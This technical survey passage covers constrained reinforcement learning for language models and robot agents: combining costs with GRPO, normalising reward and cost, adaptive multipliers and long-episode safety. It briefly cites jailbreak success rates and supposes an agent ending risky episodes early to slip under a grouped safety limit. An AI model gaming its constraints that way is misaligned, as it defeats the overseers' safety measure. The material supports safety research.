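Critics for language models, such as the two in Safe RLHF, are usually about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method without a critic that many people now use to train language models. A designer can add a cost limit to GRPO but then has to choose how to put reward and cost on a common scale, and that choice changes what the multiplier does.

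### How GRPO estimates an advantage

For each prompt, the model writes a group of G responses, and a rule or a reward model scores them. If response i has reward r_i, every token in it gets the same advantage,

A_i = (r_i − m)/σ,

where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Responses that beat the others to the same prompt become more likely. The rest of the update follows PPO, with the same clipping, except that the KL penalty enters the objective directly instead of being part of the reward.

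*DeepSeekMath* drops the critic because a second large network takes a lot of memory and computation, and because accurate predictions at every token are hard to learn when the reward model scores only the last token. The group average replaces those predictions but requires many samples, 64 responses per question in the paper.

Removing critics saves even more in constrained training, because the cost critic goes too. In a driving experiment by Girgis and colleagues, the PPO-Lagrangian baseline needed a second model with 3 billion parameters and separate outputs for the reward and each constraint, which trained for 200 steps before policy training could start. With GRPO, adding a constraint requires only one more score per response, and the multiplier update stays the same.

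The disadvantage is that GRPO doesn't identify which part of a response caused the harm. It penalizes every token equally, including those in a polite opening sentence, whereas a good cost critic picks out the word that commits the model to a harmful answer. Over many samples the error partly averages out, because harmless responses have polite openings too, but it matters more in long agent episodes.

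### Two ways to combine reward and cost

One option is to compute S = R − λC for every response and then normalise S within the group. The other is to standardise reward and cost separately, then subtract λ times the standardised cost from the standardised reward.

Let z_R and z_C be the standardised reward and cost of a response, and let σ_R, σ_C and σ_S be the standard deviations of R, C and S in its group. The response's reward differs from the group mean by σ_R·z_R and its cost by σ_C·z_C, so S differs from its own mean by σ_R·z_R − λσ_C·z_C. Dividing by σ_S gives the advantage when one combines first:

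A = (σ_R/σ_S)·z_R − (λσ_C/σ_S)·z_C, with σ_S² = σ_R² + λ²σ_C² − 2λ·Cov(R, C).

Girgis and colleagues derive this result for any number of constraints. Both weights have the same denominator, which depends on λ, so raising one multiplier rescales the weights on the reward and on every other constraint. Normalising first gives weights of 1 and λ instead.

The table works this out for a group of four responses, two of which violate a constraint.

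| Response | Reward | Cost | Combine first, λ = 0.2 | Combine first, λ = 1 | Normalise first, λ = 0.2 | Normalise first, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1 | 1.00 | −0.45 | 1.14 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.8 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.34 | 0.65 | 1.45 |
| C | 0.6 | 1 | −1.00 | −1.34 | −0.65 | −1.45 |
| D | 0.4 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.45 | −1.14 | −0.34 |
| Weight on z_R | | | 1.12 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weight on z_C | | | 0.50 | 1.12 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

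Between the two settings, λ rises fivefold. If one normalises first, the weight on cost also rises fivefold and the weight on reward stays the same. If one combines first, the weight on cost slightly more than doubles and the weight on reward falls by more than half.

Even so, combining first is more faithful within this group. It divides the reward and cost terms by the same number, so the advantages still rank the responses by R − λC. At λ = 1, response A scores 0 and response D scores 0.4, so the update should favour D. Normalising first ranks A higher because the effective multiplier is again λσ_R/σ_C, which here is 0.45 instead of 1.

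Combining reward and cost before normalising causes a problem when one of them doesn't vary within a group. Suppose all four responses have a reward of 1 and the costs are as in the table. S then varies only because of λC, so σ_S equals λσ_C and λ cancels. The two violating responses get an advantage of −1 and the other two get +1, whether λ is 0.001 or 10. Normalising first gives −λ and +λ, so a small multiplier has a small effect. Groups like this are common with yes/no scores, so when the signals are combined first, the cost often keeps its full effect even as λ falls towards zero.

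*GDPO* (2026) also normalises each signal before combining them, but for training with several rewards and no cost limit. It points out that combining first can erase differences between groups. Suppose there are two groups of two responses, scored on two yes/no rewards. The worse response in each group earns neither reward, while the better response earns one in the first group and both in the second. Combining first gives advantages of −1 and +1 in both groups, while normalising first gives −1 and +1 in the first group and −2 and +2 in the second.

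However, normalising first doesn't guarantee that a safe response gets a higher advantage than an unsafe one. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training caregiver agents, warns about this when safety is just one of five normalised rewards. An episode with a goal score of 8 and a safety violation could then have a higher advantage than a safe episode with a goal score of 5. An adaptive multiplier helps only if it rises enough to reverse that order.

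### Tests of Constrained GRPO

Constrained GRPO, the method of Girgis and colleagues, normalises the reward and costs before combining them. It uses yes/no costs and scales the weights on the reward and costs to add up to 1. Girgis and colleagues compared this method with combining before normalising in three settings.

The simplest environment is a 10 × 10 grid where an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. A fifth of the squares are lava, and the agent has a battery that it must stop to recharge. The limits for stepping on lava and for a low battery were both 1%. Each of five seeds trained for 512,000 episodes, in groups of eight. When the reward and costs were combined before normalising, both violation rates fell almost to zero early on and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. Normalising first let the rates rise towards their limits and made training more stable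 across seeds.

The near-zero rates satisfy the safety constraint, but the agent could have used the remaining permitted cost to reach more goals. A further test with fixed weights makes the cause clearer. When the runs combined before normalising, a lava weight of only 0.01 brought lava visits close to their minimum. When they normalised first, visits fell gradually as the weight increased, and the agent reached the goal more often. This would be expected if many groups contain eight successful episodes, because λ then cancels.

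The second test used NAVSIM, a driving benchmark. A vision-language model with 3 billion parameters took a scene as input and produced a four-second path as text. After supervised training, Girgis and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning on about 11,000 scenes, in groups of 16. The reward covered progress, comfort and similar qualities. Three constraints required the car to avoid at-fault collisions, stay in the drivable area and drive in the correct direction, each in 99% of scenes.

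The evaluation has two stages. Stage 1 contains 450 real scenes, and Stage 2 contains 5,462 synthetic ones where the car starts in a poor position or at a bad angle and has to correct itself. The overall score lies between 0 and 1, and violating any hard rule makes it zero for that scene.

| Measure | Normalise first | Combine first | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, Stage 1 | 0.774 | 0.743 | 0.737 |
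| Score, Stage 2 | 0.516 | 0.436 | 0.536 |
| At-fault collisions, Stage 1 | 4.3% | 4.5% | 1.4% |
| At-fault collisions, Stage 2 | 14.7% | 19.0% | 10.5% |
| Left drivable area, Stage 1 | 7.2% | 11.3% | 10.9% |
| Left drivable area, Stage 2 | 17.0% | 21.6% | 18.8% |
| Progress, Stage 1 | 0.796 | 0.868 | 0.721 |

Normalising first beat combining first in both stages, by a larger margin in Stage 2, which has twelve times as many scenes. PPO-Lagrangian had the best score on the harder scenes and caused a third as many collisions as normalising first in Stage 1, but it left the drivable area more often and made less progress. None of the three methods kept all three violation rates below 1% in either stage. The results include one score per method with no spread over seeds, so the 0.037 lead of normalising first over PPO-Lagrangian in Stage 1 is weak evidence that it is better.

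The multipliers behaved as the algebra predicts. When the reward and costs were combined before normalising, the weight on staying in the drivable area climbed almost to its maximum and the weight on reward fell almost to zero, yet the car kept making more progress and never satisfied the limit. In any group where all 16 paths obey the constraints, or all break them in the same way, dividing by σ_S restores the reward signal to full strength, even if its weight is tiny. When they were normalised before combining, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps. Collisions later increased, and their multiplier rose sharply in response.

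Girgis and colleagues also tried using the overall score as the reward, with no multipliers. The Stage 1 score fell to 0.612, below the model's 0.651 before reinforcement learning. A reward that drops to zero after any violation gives no credit for progress towards compliance, and a group in which every path breaks a rule provides no signal.

The third test used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The reward was for short answers and correctness was a constraint, which reverses their usual roles. Two more constraints covered the answer's format. The table shows the share of test answers that were correct.

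| Model size | Required in training | Normalise first | Combine first | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.75 | 0.712 | 0.640 | 0.604 |
| 3 billion | 0.90 | 0.802 | 0.751 | 0.642 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.887 | 0.731 | 0.891 |

Normalising first was better than combining first at every model size. With normalising first, Constrained GRPO was much more accurate than PPO-Lagrangian at 3 billion parameters, probably because the PPO run went wrong. That PPO model's answers averaged 753 tokens, more than twice as long as those of the smaller and larger PPO models, and only 76% had the correct format, against a requirement of 99%. At 7 billion parameters, the two methods were about equally accurate, and Constrained GRPO's answers were 22% shorter. These results show that Constrained GRPO can match PPO-Lagrangian without a critic, but not that it is generally more accurate.

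Girgis and colleagues warn that one impossible constraint can stall progress on all the others. In their method, the weights add up to 1, so the multiplier of a constraint that the policy can never satisfy keeps growing until it takes nearly all the weight.

### When violations are rare

Suppose 1% of responses violate a constraint. The chance that a group of eight contains at least one violation is 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%. In the other 92.3% of groups, every cost is zero, so every deviation from the mean is zero. Implementations either add a small constant to the standard deviation or skip the group, and *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the gradient is zero in both cases. If costs are normalised before being combined with rewards, the cost term contributes no gradient in these groups even when the rewards vary.

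A critic could do better here when a response moves towards a violation and then turns back. An accurate cost critic predicts a higher cost after the first move, even though no violation occurs. GRPO treats that response exactly like one that was never at risk. The critic's benefit is smaller in practice, because rare costs also lead it to predict zero everywhere.

Now take a group of eight with a single violation of cost c. The mean cost is c/8 and the standard deviation is c√7/8. The standardised cost of the violating response is therefore

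(c − c/8)/(c√7/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65.

The cost c cancels, so a minor breach and a catastrophe get the same penalty if each is the only violation in its group. (Code that computes the standard deviation with G − 1 instead of G gives 2.47, which also doesn't depend on c.) If four of the eight responses have the same violation, each of those four has a standardised cost of 1, so a violation counts for more when it is unusual within its group.

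| Group size | Groups with a violation, at a 1% rate | Groups with a violation, at a 0.1% rate | Standardised cost of a single violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.7% | 0.8% | 2.65 |
| 16 | 14.9% | 1.6% | 3.87 |
| 64 | 47.4% | 6.2% | 7.94 |

Larger groups contain more violations, but they don't restore information about severity, and they take more compute to generate. The multiplier λ rises while the measured rate is above the limit, but it can't make up for the missing signal because multiplying a cost advantage of zero by a larger λ still gives zero.

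Graded costs help because responses can differ in risk even when none of them is a violation. Another remedy is to include more prompts that tend to provoke violations, as Safe RLHF did. The measured violation rate then no longer reflects ordinary use, and the limit has to account for that.

One can also apply the penalty after normalising, so that subtracting the group average can't remove it. Rownak and colleagues do this in their critic-free method for controlling a hybrid vehicle. They normalise the return at each step, with a lower bound on the standard deviation so that tiny differences don't become huge advantages. They then subtract a penalty proportional to the violation, up to a cap, and add a fixed bonus for episodes that meet the constraint. Worse violations therefore get larger penalties until the cap is reached, and a group in which every episode fails still gets a training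 signal.

Their theorem states that violating episodes will have a lower average advantage than successful ones if the penalty weight is large enough. But the required weight is inversely proportional to the smallest violation in the batch, so a very small violation can push it above any fixed maximum.

### Adaptive multipliers for length, instructions and collisions

Critic-free training with an adaptive multiplier has already spread beyond Constrained GRPO, often to constraints that have little to do with safety. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, use it to shorten the reasoning of maths models. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, and the average response must stay within a budget of B tokens. For a response of length L, the cost in the policy update is

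max(0, L/B − 1),

so a response 50% over budget costs 0.5 and one within budget costs nothing. The multiplier instead rises or falls with the average of L/B − 1, without the floor at zero. It can therefore come down again, unlike the multiplier in RePO, but short responses can offset long ones in the average.

LACONIC combines reward and cost before normalising. Without the floor at zero in the policy update, training became unstable and drifted towards extremely short responses, because shorter responses always had a lower cost. The order of normalising probably made this worse. When all the responses in a group are correct, they differ only in cost, so normalising gives differences in length full weight at any positive λ. With the floor, all responses within the budget have the same cost, which removes the pressure to shorten them further, where it does most harm.

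Liu, Zhao and colleagues also cap λ at B/(L_max − B), where L_max is the longest response allowed in training. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, the cap is 1, so a correct answer of any permitted length never scores below a wrong one. On four maths benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 50.3% correct with 2,462 tokens per response, compared with 51.1% and 5,176 tokens before training. The average test response exceeded the 2,000-token budget because the limit applied to the training problems and the hardest benchmark needed almost 4,000 tokens.

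*HIPO* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) rewards usefulness to the user and constrains compliance with the system prompt, the developer's instructions that come before the user's request. A larger language model scores both from 0 to 1 in separate queries, so that one judgement doesn't influence the other. Average compliance must be at least 0.7. HIPO normalises the scores first, then adds λ times the compliance advantage to the usefulness advantage.

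The data consisted of 2,000 pairs of system and user prompts, half of them in conflict, with 200 pairs held out for testing. These are the scores on the conflicting test prompts for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest of the five models:

| Training | Compliance with system prompt | Usefulness to user |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Compliance only | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| Usefulness only | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| HIPO | 0.70 | 0.47 |

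The larger Qwen3-8B reached 0.70 and 0.72 with HIPO. The constraint produces a better compromise than optimizing either objective alone, but the comparison has no baseline trained on a fixed weighted sum of the two scores, so it doesn't show what adapting λ contributes. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the method enforces compliance only on average.

Following a system prompt makes a model safer only if the prompt asks for something safe. Many of these prompts concern a persona or a format, and Chen and colleagues warn that the same training would make a model more obedient to a malicious system prompt. They also tested Qwen3-1.7B with a safety prompt on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts. HIPO reduced the attack success rate from 30.6% to 22.6%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 7.6% to 8.6%. With supervised fine-tuning, 32.5% of attacks succeeded and the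 model refused 28.1% of harmless requests.

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies a safety constraint to train robot arms to avoid collisions, using a video model to predict the outcome of each proposed movement. An episode's cost is the average of its 16 highest predicted contact probabilities, with a limit of 0.2. Like Constrained GRPO, the method normalises first. On tasks with obstacles near the target object, it completed 53.3% of episodes without a collision, compared with 45.0% for the best baseline. With obstacles further along the arm's path, it was barely ahead, at 49.6% to 49.5%.

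Little of that gain seems to come from adapting the multiplier. On one task, the rate of safe success was 48% with adaptation and 46% without it. The reported rates fit a test of 50 episodes, in which case the difference is a single episode. The starting value of λ mattered far more. Safe success was 38% when λ started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, and the chosen policy's predicted cost was 0.101, well below the limit. If the cost stays below the limit, λ should eventually fall to zero, so the result depends heavily on where λ started and when training stopped.

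Unlike Safe RLHF, none of these experiments limits harmful text directly. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2026) proposes a version of GRPO with multipliers for safety and fairness constraints, but its experiments test other parts of the framework.

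## Training agents over long episodes

For most of the language models discussed so far, an episode was a single response. An agent's episode spans many turns, in which it reads web pages or files, writes text, calls tools and receives the results, until it finishes the task or reaches the turn limit. The constrained problem is formally the same, but episodes are scarcer and harm is harder to trace to its cause.

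For example, an episode of 50 turns with 400 tokens each has 20,000 tokens, and a batch of 128 such episodes has about 2.6 million. Episodes also vary in length, since looking up opening hours may take five turns and booking a trip may take 50. If an agent misreads an account name on turn 3 and therefore deletes the wrong account on turn 48, GRPO would penalize all 20,000 tokens equally for the deletion.

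Some actions in a long episode are irreversible. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) notes that a content filter can't correct a robot's physical action after the fact, and that one perception error can cascade through a long sequence of actions. Payments and deletions pose much the same problem.

### Noise in the measured cost

The multiplier λ depends on the measured violation rate, and a few long episodes give a poor estimate of a low rate. If the true rate and the limit are both 2%, λ should not change. For independent episodes, the standard error of the measured rate is √(0.02 × 0.98/n), where n is the number of episodes in the batch.

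| Episodes per batch | Expected violations | Standard error, percentage points | Batches with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 52% |
| 128 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 7.5% |
| 512 | 10.2 | 0.6 | under 0.01% |
| 2,048 | 41 | 0.3 | practically none |

With 128 episodes per batch, about 11% of batches have five or more violations even when the true rate is at the 2% limit, so the measured rate in those batches is nearly twice the limit or higher. If the step size for the multiplier λ is 10, a real excess of one percentage point raises λ by 0.10 per batch, while a typical sampling error moves it by 0.12. Most of the change in λ from one batch to the next is then due to chance. Detecting a real rise to 3% at two standard errors takes about nine batches, or 1,200 episodes.

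Episodes in a batch are often not independent either. If the 128 episodes are eight attempts at each of 16 tasks, and attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.3, the batch carries as much information as 41 independent episodes, and the standard error rises to 2.2 points.

Smoothing the measurements with a moving average that keeps 90% of its old value at each batch reduces the standard error from 1.2 to about 0.3 points if episodes are independent. But the average then takes seven batches to reflect half of a sudden change, which is long for a run of 50 or 100 updates. PID control is less attractive here than in a simulator because its proportional term passes the noise directly into λ. Its derivative term is even noisier, since the difference between two noisy rates has a standard error of 1.7 points. A small integral step, a smoothed rate and a good starting value for λ suit this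 setting better.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of models that control robots, warns that sampling error can also make either Lagrangian methods or CPO exceed the limit on expected cost, and that neither guarantees safety in a particular episode.

### Averages across short and long episodes

A precise average can still hide the problem. Suppose 90% of episodes are short and 0.5% of them contain a violation, while the other 10% are long and 15% of those contain one. The overall rate is

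0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 15% = 1.95%,

which satisfies a limit of 2%. The long episodes cause 77% of the violations, and someone who uses the agent only for long tasks meets one in every seven episodes or so. If the share of long tasks doubles after deployment, the overall rate rises to 3.4% although the agent has not changed. This is the offsetting that a limit on average cost allows between prompts in Safe RLHF, with length as the dividing line.

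Long episodes can have more violations even if the agent is equally careful on every turn. With a constant risk of 0.1% per turn, a violation occurs in 0.5% of five-turn episodes and 15% of 162-turn episodes. A limit on violations per turn would therefore not distinguish between the two groups. To keep the rate in the longer episodes below 2%, the risk per turn would have to fall to about one in 8,000.

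The natural remedy is to give each group of tasks its own limit and multiplier, and to update each multiplier using that group's measured cost. A single λ penalizes every violation equally, so training removes violations wherever doing so sacrifices the least reward. Separate multipliers can impose a larger penalty on long tasks, where caution may reduce reward more.

The groups should depend on something fixed before the episode starts, such as the type of task or the typical number of turns the starting model needs. If episodes are grouped by actual length, the agent could get around the limit by ending a risky episode early, which would move the violation into the group that is still below its limit. Grouping by actual length is also a problem when code closes a batch before every episode has finished. If half of the long episodes in the example were discarded as incomplete, the measured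 rate would be 1.26% instead of 1.95%, and λ would fall.

Separate limits make the violation estimates noisier. A batch of 128 contains about 13 long episodes, and at a true violation rate of 2%, 77% of batches would have no violations in those episodes. The designer can sample long tasks more often than users request them, then weight each group by its real share of requests when reporting the overall rate. If long tasks make up half the batch, the standard error of their estimated violation rate falls from 3.9 to 1.75 percentage points.

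### Cost so far and turns remaining

An agent can also keep a running tally of its costs in its context, for example "7 of 10 paid searches used". If the limit applies to the expected sum of costs, the best next action depends only on future reward and λ times future cost, so the tally helps only when it predicts something about the rest of the episode. If every episode has its own budget, the agent needs the tally because it should act differently with one search left than with nine.

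If only the first violation in an episode has a cost, an agent that can see a tally of harm has no further reason to be careful after that violation. Ending the episode there prevents this, as does assigning a smaller cost to each later violation.

The number of turns left matters as well. At a risk of 0.1% per turn, the probability of a future violation is 15% with 162 turns left and 0.5% with five left. A critic that sees the same web page in both cases, but not the turn number, can only predict something in between. With a fixed maximum of H turns, one can drop the discount and train

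V_C(s, t) = expected c_t + V_C(s′, t + 1), with V_C = 0 after turn H.

Here t counts turns. Discounting per token would give a harm at the end of 20,000 tokens almost no weight at the beginning.

Finite horizons also have a theoretical advantage. The error term in CPO's bound has (1 − γ)² in its denominator, so it becomes infinite without discounting. The same argument over exactly H turns gives a finite term, H(H − 1)ε_C·D, where D is the average distance between the old and new policies in each turn and ε_C is again the largest expected cost advantage. For 50 turns, H(H − 1) is 2,450, which is still far too large for the bound to guarantee that a realistic update meets the cost limit. But the bound does show that, for a given policy change, doubling the length of an episode roughly quadruples the possible error in the predicted cost.

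### SafeVLA: constrained training of household robots

The best-documented experiments on long episodes with large pretrained models come from robotics. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied PPO-Lagrangian to a VLA that had been trained to imitate expert demonstrations. The robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both in simulated homes drawn from a collection of 150,000 layouts. Its policy could look back over 100 steps.

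Five kinds of event counted as costs: getting stuck or colliding in a tight corner, hitting something the robot had seen earlier but no longer saw, damaging fragile objects near the target, knocking over precariously placed items, and touching dangerous equipment. Each violation added a cost of 1. When an event involved a sequence of steps, the last step received the whole cost. Zhang and colleagues leave a better way of dividing the cost among the steps to future work.

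Training used the sum of all five costs and a single multiplier, λ, which started at 0.001 and had a step size of 0.035. The limit was 20% of the cost reached by FLaRe, a method that fine-tunes the same kind of model for task success alone. For finding objects, the limit was about 2.3 violations per episode. The starting model had 13.5, so the first update would have raised λ by about 0.39 if it used the raw count. Cost fell below the limit within about a million steps and stayed there, while λ took much longer to settle. Runs lasted 15 million steps for finding and for picking up objects, and 25 million for fetching them.

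Each cell below gives the success rate and the average number of violations per episode. The last column shows results for a version of FLaRe that subtracts the costs, multiplied by a fixed weight, from the reward.

| Task | SafeVLA | FLaRe | FLaRe with fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 86.5% / 1.85 | 82.2% / 12.36 | 75.0% / 4.76 |
| Pick up an object | 92.8% / 0.37 | 91.2% / 7.08 | 91.8% / 7.50 |
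| Fetch an object | 63.7% / 8.08 | 60.5% / 43.36 | 45.0% / 18.19 |

The paper's main result is an 83.58% reduction in cost compared with FLaRe. This matches the reduction in the sum of the three tasks' costs, and fetching accounts for 69% of that sum for FLaRe. The reductions for the individual tasks are 85%, 95% and 81%, and success did not fall.

The robot still committed about eight violations each time it fetched something. Setting each limit at 20% of an unsafe baseline's cost gives the most dangerous task the loosest limit. If the limit for fetching was 20% of FLaRe's test cost, it was 8.7, and SafeVLA roughly met it. Another table in the paper gives SafeVLA's cost on this task as 8.98, which would slightly exceed that limit. An absolute limit for each task would have exposed the problem before training.

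The evidence for an adaptive multiplier is reasonable but incomplete. On the pick-up task, the fixed penalty produced more violations than no penalty, so its weight was clearly wrong for that task. Zhang and colleagues also tried a range of fixed penalties and report that none of those within the cost limit matched the adaptive version's success rate. They do not separate short episodes from long ones in this comparison, so it is unclear whether adaptation helps more or less as episodes lengthen.

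More elaborate updates of the multiplier brought no consistent benefit. The PID version had the lowest cost for finding objects (1.64), the augmented Lagrangian had the lowest for fetching (7.99), and the plain update had by far the lowest for picking up. The training environment mattered more. When the researchers trained the robot in simple one-room scenes without the hazards, it couldn't learn to avoid them. The cost of finding objects rose from 1.85 to 5.01, higher than with the fixed penalty in the full environment, and success fell to 64.5%.

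Some of the safe behavior the robot learned held even when it failed the task. On a set of practically impossible tasks, FLaRe averaged 71.7 violations per episode, while SafeVLA averaged 2.2 because it explored for a while and then mostly stopped. Changing the word order of the instructions cut SafeVLA's success at finding objects to 19.5%, but its safety cost stayed at 1.3. This is encouraging for agents that will meet instructions they don't understand.

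### Where the gain disappeared

The baselines in *SafeDojo*'s robot-arm experiments include SafeVLA and ordinary PPO, both starting from the same fine-tuned model. The results cover four groups of tasks, one of which takes about twice as long as the others. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the arm completed the task without a collision.

| Task group | Average steps with PPO | PPO, near obstacles | SafeVLA, near obstacles | PPO, distant obstacles | SafeVLA, distant obstacles |
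|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 171 | 73.0 | 79.5 | 48.5 | 55.5 |
| Spatial | 254 | 28.0 | 34.5 | 47.0 | 61.0 |
| Object | 257 | 27.0 | 35.0 | 57.5 | 62.5 |
| Long | 461 | 31.5 | 31.0 | 20.0 | 19.0 |

(The step counts are for near obstacles.) Adding the constraint improved safe success by 5 to 14 points in all three shorter groups, with both kinds of obstacle, but made practically no difference in the long group. With near obstacles, SafeVLA completed 38% of the long tasks, compared with 49% for PPO. It had fewer successes that involved a collision, but no more collision-free ones. The constraint seems to have turned unsafe successes into failures, as a penalty does when a policy hasn't learned a safe way to do the task.

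The result is tentative. The rates are consistent with 200 episodes per cell, which would give a difference of this kind a standard error of four to five points, and the long tasks may be harder for reasons unrelated to their length. On the long tasks, SafeDojo matched the fine-tuned starting model at 34.0% with near obstacles and beat it by 2.5 points with distant ones. Still, one would expect this pattern if the cost signal weakens over long episodes.

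SafeDojo compared adaptive and fixed multipliers on one of the shorter tasks, so the result doesn't show which works better over long episodes. Safe success rose only slightly, and overall task success fell from 68% to 60%.

### The case for acting only near danger

Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, object that SafeVLA limits only expected cost, so rare but critical violations remain, and that its multiplier tends to oscillate. A penalty that applies everywhere, they add, makes a policy too conservative, which hurts most in long tasks. Their alternative uses reachability. Instead of the sum of future costs, their critic predicts the worst moment still to come, in terms of a safety margin ℓ that is positive in safe states and negative in violations. Its training target is

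(1 − γ)ℓ(s) + γ·min(ℓ(s), Q(s′, a′)),

where Q(s′, a′) is the critic's prediction for the next state and action. The minimum carries a future violation back to earlier steps without adding up its duration.

The critic's prediction then determines the objective of the policy update. Where the critic predicts a safe future, the update uses only the reward. Elsewhere, the update ignores the reward and pushes the action towards a higher predicted margin. The strength of that push is a multiplier that follows the average cost per episode. ShieldVLA therefore keeps the adaptive weight and the limit on expected cost that its paper criticises, but applies them only in dangerous states.

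In these results, an episode counts as a success only if the robot reaches its goal with no violation.

| Environment | SafeVLA, success / cost | ShieldVLA, success / cost |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulated car | 22% / 2.66 | 32% / 1.30 |
| Wheeled robot indoors | 34% / 14.6 | 54% / 6.90 |
| Household navigation | 59% / 1.82 | 68% / 1.44 |
| Household fetching | 34% / 8.98 | 49% / 5.50 |
| Robot arm | 34% / 13.4 | 45% / 3.50 |

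Tayal and Nambi report an average cost reduction of 57%, but averaging the five percentages in their table gives 47%, and summing the costs before computing the reduction gives 55%. Cost fell in all five environments. They trained ShieldVLA with three seeds per environment, and the spread across seeds was much smaller than its lead over SafeVLA, though they give no spread for SafeVLA.

SafeVLA's success rate is lower under the stricter definition. Its paper reports that it found the object in 86.5% of episodes, but only 59% of episodes in the navigation test above were both successful and free of violations. For fetching, the figures are 63.7% and 34%. These come from different evaluations, so the gap is approximate, but with an average of 1.8 violations per episode, many successful episodes clearly had at least one.

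Tayal and Nambi tested their critic without the switch, using it in an ordinary Lagrangian penalty on the wheeled robot. Cost was 7.80, compared with 14.6 for SafeVLA and 6.90 for the full method, so most of the reduction in cost came without the switch. Success was 33%, compared with 34% for SafeVLA and 54% for the full method, so the switch accounts for the gain in success. This supports their claim that a penalty in every state limits the policy's performance, although they ran the comparison in only one environment.

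### Agents that use tools

There is much less evidence for agents that work with text and software. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) presents MOSAIC, which trains safe tool use over several steps but has no cost limit or multiplier. It adds up a safety and appropriateness score from 0 to 3, a format score from 0 to 2, and a penalty for long turns. A judge model assigns the first score by comparing whole episodes, so it can score an agent that refuses at the start higher than one that stops halfway through a harmful task. Scoring each step separately would easily miss that difference.

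Adding the scores has the weakness of fixing the trade-off between them. The penalty for a turn of L tokens is max(0, (L − 400)/400), so a turn of 1,200 tokens loses 2 points, two-thirds of the whole range for safety. The formula does not adjust if harmful actions become more frequent during training. Still, the method's comparison of whole episodes would combine well with a separate limit on harm.

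In *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents*, Si, Jang and colleagues (2025) minimise the money spent on calls to language models, subject to a constraint on reliability. This reverses the usual setup, in which cost is constrained. In each round, a cheap model answers a question, an expensive one checks the answer and gives its own, and a policy chooses whether to accept either answer or go another round. An episode has at most four rounds.

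The trained policy is a separate network with three layers of 64 units, small enough for CPO's trust-region step. It keeps every action whose probability exceeds a threshold, so several answers may remain. In at least 80% or 90% of cases, depending on the setting, these answers must include the correct one if any sequence of choices would have produced it. The method reduced spending by up to 30% compared with other cost-aware methods on two question-answering benchmarks.

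The CPO step alone wouldn't guarantee that reliability, because it only requires an upper bound on reliability to exceed the target, and the true reliability can be below the target. The guarantee comes from adjusting the threshold, with a final adjustment on questions held out from training. A similar final step could be used for safety, with fresh episodes used after training to set a threshold for blocking or escalating an agent's actions. But four rounds with three choices are much simpler than fifty turns of free text. A set of possible answers is also useful only when someone can choose among them, and an agent making a payment can't carry out a set of alternatives.

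*Dual-Constrained Agentic PPO for Web Agents Under Multi-Cost Budgets* (Dubois, Moreau and Lefèvre, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, is the closest match to the method in the earlier sections. Its method gives a web agent separate limits on tool calls, delay and money, each with its own multiplier. It also tries to reduce the average loss in the worst 10% of episodes, where losses come from irreversible errors such as a mistaken payment or a deleted account. The test it describes uses 1,560 tasks from 62 website templates, with no template shared between training and testing. It uses five seeds and compares the method with three baselines that remove one or both of its parts.

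That is a sensible design, but the preprint doesn't support its claims. It reports higher success, lower costs and fewer severe failures without giving numbers for any of them. The main text describes an evaluation as complete, but the abstract only recommends one. The preprint doesn't name the language model, and one of its references for the limits of current web agents is an article on grouping credit card customers.

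The measure of severe failures, the average loss over the worst 10% of episodes, also has a problem that would remain in a better paper. Suppose irreversible errors occur in 2% of episodes. The worst 10% then contains all of those errors plus harmless episodes, so its average loss is ten times the average over all episodes, and minimising one is the same as minimising the other. To focus training on the worst errors, the designer has to choose a fraction smaller than the share of episodes with any error, such as the worst 0.5%, which is about one episode in 180 test tasks.

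### Can an agent learn a cost critic?

A cost critic would help most in these long episodes, since it could move the penalty from the deletion on turn 48 to the misreading on turn 3. But the critic needs many violations to learn from. SafeVLA trained its critic on 15 to 25 million simulated steps. A language model that writes 400 tokens per turn would generate 6 billion tokens over 15 million turns, and the agent would also need working websites or software to act on.

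SafeDojo used fewer resources by training a predictor of contact with obstacles from recorded episodes. For each task group, it used 750 episodes with a collision and 750 without. The predictor ranked a step with a contact above a step without one 97% of the time on the spatial tasks and 91% on the long ones, its lowest score. At a violation rate of 2%, an agent would need about 37,500 ordinary episodes to produce 750 violations, so researchers would have to provoke violations in a sandbox, as Safe RLHF did by attacking its model.

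A critic trained on such a balanced set predicts probabilities that are far too high for ordinary use. If half of the training episodes contain a violation but only 2% of real ones do, a prediction of 50% corresponds to a real risk of 2%, and a prediction of 90% to about 16%. Correcting the predictions doesn't change the ranking of actions, but it is necessary before comparing the predictions with a cost limit.

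ShieldVLA takes another approach to the lack of labels, using a vision-language model to score every camera frame on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is. A simple statistical fit, using one yes/no label for the whole episode, converts the weighted total of these scores into a safety margin. Replacing this graded margin with a plain collision signal cut success on the wheeled robot from 54% to 31%, because the critic then flagged too many states. The same idea could work for text, with a judge model scoring each turn for risk.

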